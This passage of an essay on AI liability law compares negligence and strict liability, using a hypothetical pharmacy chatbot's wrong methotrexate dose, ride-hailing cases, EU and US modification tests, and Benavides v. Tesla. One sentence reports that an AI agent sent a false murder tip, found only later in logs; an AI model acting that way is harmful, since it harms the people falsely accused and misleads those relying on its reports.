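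His main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits the developer doesn't collect. Suppose the chatbot still causes $10,000 of injuries a year with both safeguards in place. It earns the companies $6,000 and is worth another $30,000 to patients who would otherwise have nobody to ask. If the companies must pay for every injury, they shut the chatbot down, and patients lose far more than the injuries cost. A court judging reasonable care can weigh the benefit to patients.

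Law professor Gabriel Weil takes the other side. The same example supports his view if the patients could easily have phoned a pharmacist, so that the chatbot gave them almost no extra value. The companies then keep running a service that earns $6,000 and does $10,000 of harm, and negligence doesn't make them pay for the harm because they were careful. Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence governs how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

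In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, Weil argues that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would then be strictly liable for the harm it causes, as tiger owners are for their animals. A negligence suit usually depends on whether the defendant left out a known precaution. For the failures that worry Weil most, there may be no known precaution, and the careful decision would have been to delay the model or never release it, which juries rarely get to consider.

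Weil would add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such failures would destroy $50 billion more than its developer could ever pay. Ordinary damages leave out the $50 billion, because no solvent company would be left to sue after the disaster. Spread over the 1,000 smaller failures, it comes to $50 million each, and Weil would charge roughly that much in each smaller case, while the company can still pay. But a jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

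*Acting with AI* (2026) traces the argument for strict liability to Vladeck, who in 2014 thought it might be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. The article itself reserves strict liability for cases where the AI is purely a tool, or where nobody can reconstruct what the person and the machine each decided. It also sensibly warns against treating missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs.

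Ramakrishnan applies the earlier objection about secretive providers to both rules, and finds it especially serious because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. In Kahn's example, Anthropic apparently learned that its agent had sent the false murder tip only by combing through old logs months later, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to disclose. Strict liability helps a little, since the developer pays whether or not it knew of a flaw and so gains by finding it early. But the developer's test records would still help a patient prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts can't solve this alone and that government or neutral experts must check developers' safety work beforehand. That seems right to me for unknown risks. For a flaw like the dosing error, which a few thousand test questions would reveal, a negligence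 rule with his malfunction doctrine might solve most of the problem.

### What ride-hailing shows about care

The law on who pays for harm in ride-hailing has changed several times, and those changes should show whether making a company pay makes it safer. But researchers have mostly studied whether ride-hailing itself changed the number of road deaths.

Early studies compared American cities before and after Uber's launch and reached conflicting results. Some found fewer traffic deaths, some found no change, and one, by Barrios and colleagues, found an increase of about 3 percent. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis (2021) thought the studies disagreed because they relied on the launch date, which explains less than 3 percent of the variation in how much people used the service. They got monthly trip counts from Uber for neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people,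 from mid-2012 to the start of 2017, and matched them to federal records of fatal crashes to test whether deaths fell more where ride-hailing grew faster.

They estimated that ride-hailing cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4.0 percent. The fall was concentrated at nights and weekends, as you would expect if people who had been drinking took an Uber home, though some of the narrower night-time estimates were not statistically significant. A later version of the work, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts the fall at 5.4 percent in areas where ride-hailing operates. Uber decided which data to release but did not pay the researchers. This is better evidence than the launch-date studies, and I lean towards thinking that ride-hailing modestly reduces traffic deaths.

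None of this evidence isolates the effect of liability. The studies measure extra cars on the road and fewer drunk drivers in them, regardless of who pays for the crashes. One of Anderson and Davis's checks compares places within the same state in the same month. This helps rule out changes in drink-driving laws, but it would also cancel out most of the effect of a statewide insurance rule such as California's of July 2015. No published study seems to separate the effect of liability from that of these changes in traffic.

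Some states have since reduced the companies' liability, which might have provided a test. Florida decided in 2020 that a ride-hailing company is not liable for a crash merely because the driver was using its app, as long as the company was not itself negligent and had met its legal obligations. Texas went further in 2023, and a claimant there generally has to prove gross negligence by the company, with clear and convincing evidence, to hold it responsible for its driver.

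In theory, these shields should weaken a company's reason to screen out dangerous drivers, though probably less than one might think, because companies still pay for the compulsory insurance. With a passenger in the car, the shield matters mainly for the part of a loss above the $1,000,000 policy. Florida's law took effect in the first summer of the pandemic, when traffic was so unusual that a before-and-after comparison would mean very little. Texas would be a better place to study the effect, and Uber and Lyft hold the crash data that such a study would require.

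Car insurance generally doesn't cover assaults by drivers, so the company's own liability matters more in those cases. The first two big trials had opposite outcomes. In September 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent about passenger safety but that this was not a substantial factor in the assault, so Uber paid nothing. In February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix rejected the claims that Uber was negligent or its app defective, but held the company responsible because the driver was its apparent agent, and awarded the passenger $8.5 million. Uber said it would appeal.

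These verdicts create nearly the opposite incentives from those of a fault rule. The Phoenix jury awarded large damages without finding carelessness, while the jury that did find carelessness awarded nothing. The Phoenix result works like strict liability, and with thousands of similar suits pending, it gives Uber a strong reason to prevent assaults by any means it can find, including measures no jury would have thought to require. The same reasoning could make a pharmacy liable for a chatbot that customers reasonably believe speaks for it.

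Uber made most of its safety changes before either verdict. In 2018 it began repeating drivers' background checks every year, put an emergency button in the app and stopped forcing individual assault victims into private arbitration. Uber's own safety reports list 5,981 reported cases of the most serious kinds of sexual assault in the United States for 2017 and 2018, 3,824 for the next two years and 2,717 for 2021 and 2022. Part of that fall is due to the pandemic, which cut the number of trips, and the figures omit the many assaults that victims never report.

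It is also unclear whether fear of lawsuits caused the changes. The 2018 measures followed a wave of press coverage about assaults by drivers, and Uber was preparing to go public at the time. In July 2025, two months before the San Francisco trial, Uber began letting women in some American cities request women drivers. Lyft had introduced a similar feature in 2023, so the trial may not have been the reason.

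## Whether courts can tell which layer caused the harm

A rule that divides a loss by fault needs a court to find the fault. In the example with two safeguards, the fault rule did better than every fixed split, but a company that expected courts to miss its failure at least half the time had no reason to pay for its safeguard. If courts usually can't tell which company failed, litigation will cost a great deal and produce an answer that is close to a guess. In that case, joint liability or a rule that names one payer in advance looks better.

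### Five explanations for one wrong dose

Suppose that in June the chatbot told the methotrexate patient to take the drug daily. At least five failures could explain it, and each would leave evidence in a different place.

| Possible cause | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses dosing schedules even when the source text is clear | Test results on dosing questions | Model provider |
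| The pharmacy's instructions told the chatbot to keep answers short and avoid referrals | A dated copy of the instructions in force that day | Pharmacy |
| The database was out of date, or used "qw" | The passages that went to the model with the question | Pharmacy, or the firm that supplies the database |
| Fine-tuning weakened a safeguard | The training examples, and the same tests before and after | Pharmacy for the examples, and whoever ran the training for the tuned model |
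| The provider changed the model without telling anyone | The version number attached to the answer, and the provider's change log | Provider or hosting platform |

Many of the useful records would come from the pharmacy, but it is the company the patient is most likely to sue, and it may not have kept any of them.

More than one explanation can be true at once. Suppose an expert obtains every record and asks the chatbot the patient's exact question 1,000 times under each of four conditions, with these results.

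| Model version | Wording in the database | Wrong doses per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| March | "once weekly" | 1 |
| March | "qw" | 2 |
| June | "once weekly" | 1 |
| June | "qw" | 40 |

Going back to the March version would have prevented 38 of every 40 wrong answers, and spelling out "weekly" would have prevented 39. So the update and the abbreviation almost certainly both caused the injury, but a judge cannot use these figures to split the $1,000,000, because each company can truthfully say that the error would hardly ever have happened without the other's contribution. The split has to depend on who behaved worse, for example whether the provider announced the update and whether the pharmacy retested the chatbot afterwards.

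The expert also needs the exact text that reached the model and a working copy of the March version. Providers retire old versions, and a provider facing a claim has little reason to keep a version that might show its update made things worse. Without the March version, nobody can fill in the first two rows of the table.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more hopeful. He argues that courts can trace an AI system's output back through a series of human decisions, from the choice of training goal to the user's question, and divide liability among the companies according to how specific each one's intention was and how foreseeable the harm. But he concedes a gap in the evidence, because when a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harm does not trace to any one parameter or setting. He proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable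 kind of harm, unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

That would help the patient a good deal but do less to divide the loss. If all three companies have to clear themselves and none can, the result is much the same as joint liability. For dividing the loss, Hilbert points to the American Superfund law on polluted sites, under which a company that contributed to the pollution has to prove that it owes less. He also mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries, which collects a tax on every dose and pays about 60 percent of its awards through settlements, with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on dosage answers could compensate patients in the same way. But a flat levy would cost a careless pharmacy as much as a careful one, so it wouldn't encourage care.

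### Three tests for who changed the model

It is often easier to establish who changed a model than what caused a particular answer. Three sets of rules base responsibility partly on such changes, but define "change" differently.

Under the US Senate text of the AI LEAD Act, a deployer's change is a substantial modification only if it is deliberate, the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and it alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. Sections 101 and 102 do not specify who has to prove this.

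Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, whoever makes a "substantial alteration" to a model becomes its manufacturer for the harm that results. The developer must prove that the change materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompt-writing and connecting the model to a database do not count.

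The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models underneath them. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields says that if the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose a systemic risk, the most powerful class, and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

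Suppose the pharmacy uses the provider's own fine-tuning service to train the model on 20,000 answers written by its pharmacists. Before training, the model referred 90 of every 100 doubtful dosage questions to a pharmacist. Pharmacists rarely tell a customer to ask a pharmacist, so the training examples contain hardly any referrals, and the tuned model refers only 30 in 100. The old model would have referred the patient's question.

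Under the AI LEAD Act, the pharmacy changed the design, because the bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning. But the change is not a substantial modification, because the provider authorised it by selling the fine-tuning service. The pharmacy may still be a developer of the chatbot it built. Under the model bill, the provider remains the manufacturer unless it proves both that the training was more than routine and that it could not have foreseen the loss of referrals. That would be hard for a company that sells fine-tuning to prove.

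The European threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3 × 10^24. If each answer is about 500 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and the training goes through the answers three times, it processes 30 million tokens, which takes roughly 2 × 10^20 operations on a model with a trillion parameters. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the pharmacy does not become a provider of the model. It may well be the provider of the chatbot, since it built the chatbot and put its own name on it.

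The outcome is much the same if the pharmacy instead downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing questions, or if the pharmacy changes nothing and the provider releases its June update.

| Who remains responsible for the model? | AI LEAD Act | Model bill | Commission guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy fine-tunes through the provider's service | Provider | Provider, unless it proves otherwise | Provider |
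| Pharmacy removes an open-weight model's refusals | Probably the provider, because it should have anticipated this | Provider, if it should have known that the release would enable this | Provider, because the computing is tiny |
| Provider releases its June update | Provider, because the test covers only deployers' changes | Provider | Provider |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that any later development by the original provider belongs to the same model. A provider therefore can't treat an unannounced update as a new model.

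The tests leave the provider responsible for its model in nearly every ordinary case, including the one where the pharmacy removed the safeguard that would have stopped the error. That is defensible because the pharmacy can still be liable for its own product, but it gives a court little help in dividing liability between them. Computing power is an especially poor guide to each party's share, since removing a safeguard can take very little of it. The Commission chose a high threshold to spare small developers paperwork. Its guidance is not binding and applies only to the AI Act.

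The EU's Product Liability Directive treats a change to a product as substantial if the maker did not foresee it in the original risk assessment and it creates a new hazard or raises the risk. This test applies where safety rules set no threshold. Retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing medical questions could easily meet it.

All these tests assume that a product stays the same until somebody changes it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, likewise criticize the AI Act for assuming stable risks and clearly separate roles, when AI agents adapt as they work and use several companies' tools. Article 25 won't be tested in practice soon either, because the EU has delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

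### Getting hold of the records

A patient can seek disclosure orders under the Product Liability Directive, but these may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if a company refuses to comply with an order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Telling a patient to take a weekly drug every day might well be an obvious malfunction.

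These rules help a patient suing the companies much more than they help the companies sue each other. The right to disclosure belongs to the person claiming compensation for the damage. A pharmacy that has paid the patient and wants the provider's test results for its recourse claim would probably have to rely on ordinary national procedure. A court also can't order a company to hand over a log that it has deleted.

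Companies may delete the relevant records before the patient sues. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, companies must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the directive gives the patient three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but routine deletion may have removed the conversation by then.

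The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer can't produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Six years is a sensible period, but the duty binds only the developer. Under the arrangement on Amazon's cloud, the developer never receives the conversation, and the pharmacy and the platform, which do handle it, would have no duty to keep anything. A clause extending the duty to them would be easy to draft, but it would leave pharmacies holding six years of patients' medical questions. Those records could become the subject of a dispute if a pharmacy went bankrupt, as Character.AI's chats did in its bankruptcy.

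### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury considered a case that involved both a missing record and shared fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing, killing her and severely injuring him.

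Just after the crash, the car sent Tesla a snapshot of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how the plaintiffs recruited a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the wreck in 2024. Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the cost of retrieving it.

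The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. Both sides used this data: Tesla's lawyer said it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Even with such a precise record, the jury had to decide how much each failure mattered.

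In August 2025 the jury found that Autopilot's defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and 67 percent on McGee. Law360 reported total damages of $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. That leaves about $129 million in compensation, and Tesla's 33 percent share is the $43 million that Electrek (2026) reports. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla does not owe the other $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

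The case shows that a jury can divide fault by percentage when a human and a machine both fail, but it is much weaker evidence that the percentages are right. Each percentage point was worth about $1.3 million, and juries do not explain why they chose 33 rather than 25 or 45. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly, so some of the 33 percent may reflect the company's behaviour after the crash. The division by fault also determined less than a fifth of Tesla's $243 million liability, because the punitive damages fell on Tesla alone.

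The facts were also simpler than they would be in the pharmacy case. There were two parties to compare, and McGee admitted to speeding and reaching for his phone (Andrews and DeSanto, 2026, *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Defendant-Appellant and Reversal*). Even so, the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, so the jurors had to weigh a defective product against a careless person, with no common unit for comparing the two.

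The verdict could still be overturned or reduced. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Outside groups filed briefs on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law group, challenges only the punitive damages, partly on the ground that the jury held somebody else mainly responsible. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of the three states want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

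Verdicts like this are rare because companies settle. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial. It has since settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*), so no jury will divide the blame for that crash.

Another Florida case shows what a court may do when nobody finds the cause. A Ford Mustang that the tuning company Roush had fitted with a supercharger exploded in 2017 and badly burned its owner, and experts never established why. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the judge let the jury infer a defect from the malfunction, the jury awarded $103 million against Ford, and an appeals court upheld the award in July 2026. In the pharmacy example, Ford corresponds to the model provider and Roush to the company that fine-tuned the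 model. The case is a limited guide because the judges mostly criticised the quality of Ford's arguments, but it suggests that where courts allow this inference, the original maker may be liable for harm whose cause nobody can trace.

### Whether AI services could have a timestamp

A ride-hailing app records when a driver accepts a ride. That time determines which of the three Periods applies, and the Period determines which insurer pays first, regardless of whose mistake caused the crash. The system works because accepting a ride is a single event, one company logs it, and California law requires that company to share the times with other insurers.

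In a car with driver assistance, control can pass from the software to the driver at a definite moment. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pushing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A chatbot's answer has no comparable handover, because the provider's training, the pharmacy's instructions and the database all shape every sentence.

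*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an official registry that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. The paper argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent existed and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A registry would help when an agent has no known owner, as in a cyberattack. It would add little in the methotrexate case, where the companies are known and the dispute is over their shares of the liability. The paper leaves open how well the system would work in practice.

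A more modest record could serve a chatbot. For every answer, it would contain:

- the time, the question and the answer
- the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning
- the version of the pharmacy's instructions
- the database passages that went to the model
- any filter that changed the answer and any pharmacist who approved it

Storing the logs would cost little. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, ten million answers a year fill 200 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Tampering is a bigger worry, because each company would hold evidence against itself. The pharmacy could send the provider a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text. The provider would learn nothing about the patient, but an expert could later check that the log was the original. The provider would also have to keep old versions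 of its model working for as long as patients can sue, which would cost far more than storing the logs.

Such a record still wouldn't give a court percentages. It could, however, answer yes-or-no questions, and a legislature could attach the first payment to the answers, as California did with the Periods:

1. If a pharmacist approved the answer, the pharmacy's insurer pays first.
2. If the provider changed the model after the pharmacy's last recorded test and gave less than 30 days' notice, the provider's insurer pays first.
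3. In every other case, the pharmacy's insurer pays first.

Suppose the pharmacy tested its chatbot on 12 March, the provider updated the model without notice on 3 June, and the patient got the wrong dose on 10 June. The provider's insurer would pay the patient the $1,000,000 without waiting for the expert's 4,000 test questions. It could then argue in arbitration that the "qw" in the pharmacy's database was equally to blame.

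The rule would sometimes pick the wrong company. It could also discourage providers from releasing urgent safety fixes, unless the law exempted those fixes from the notice period. And it depends on log entries from more than one company. The pharmacy's insurer could already demand such a log as a condition of cover, but only the provider or the platform can certify which version of the model gave the answer, and the insurer has no contract with the provider.
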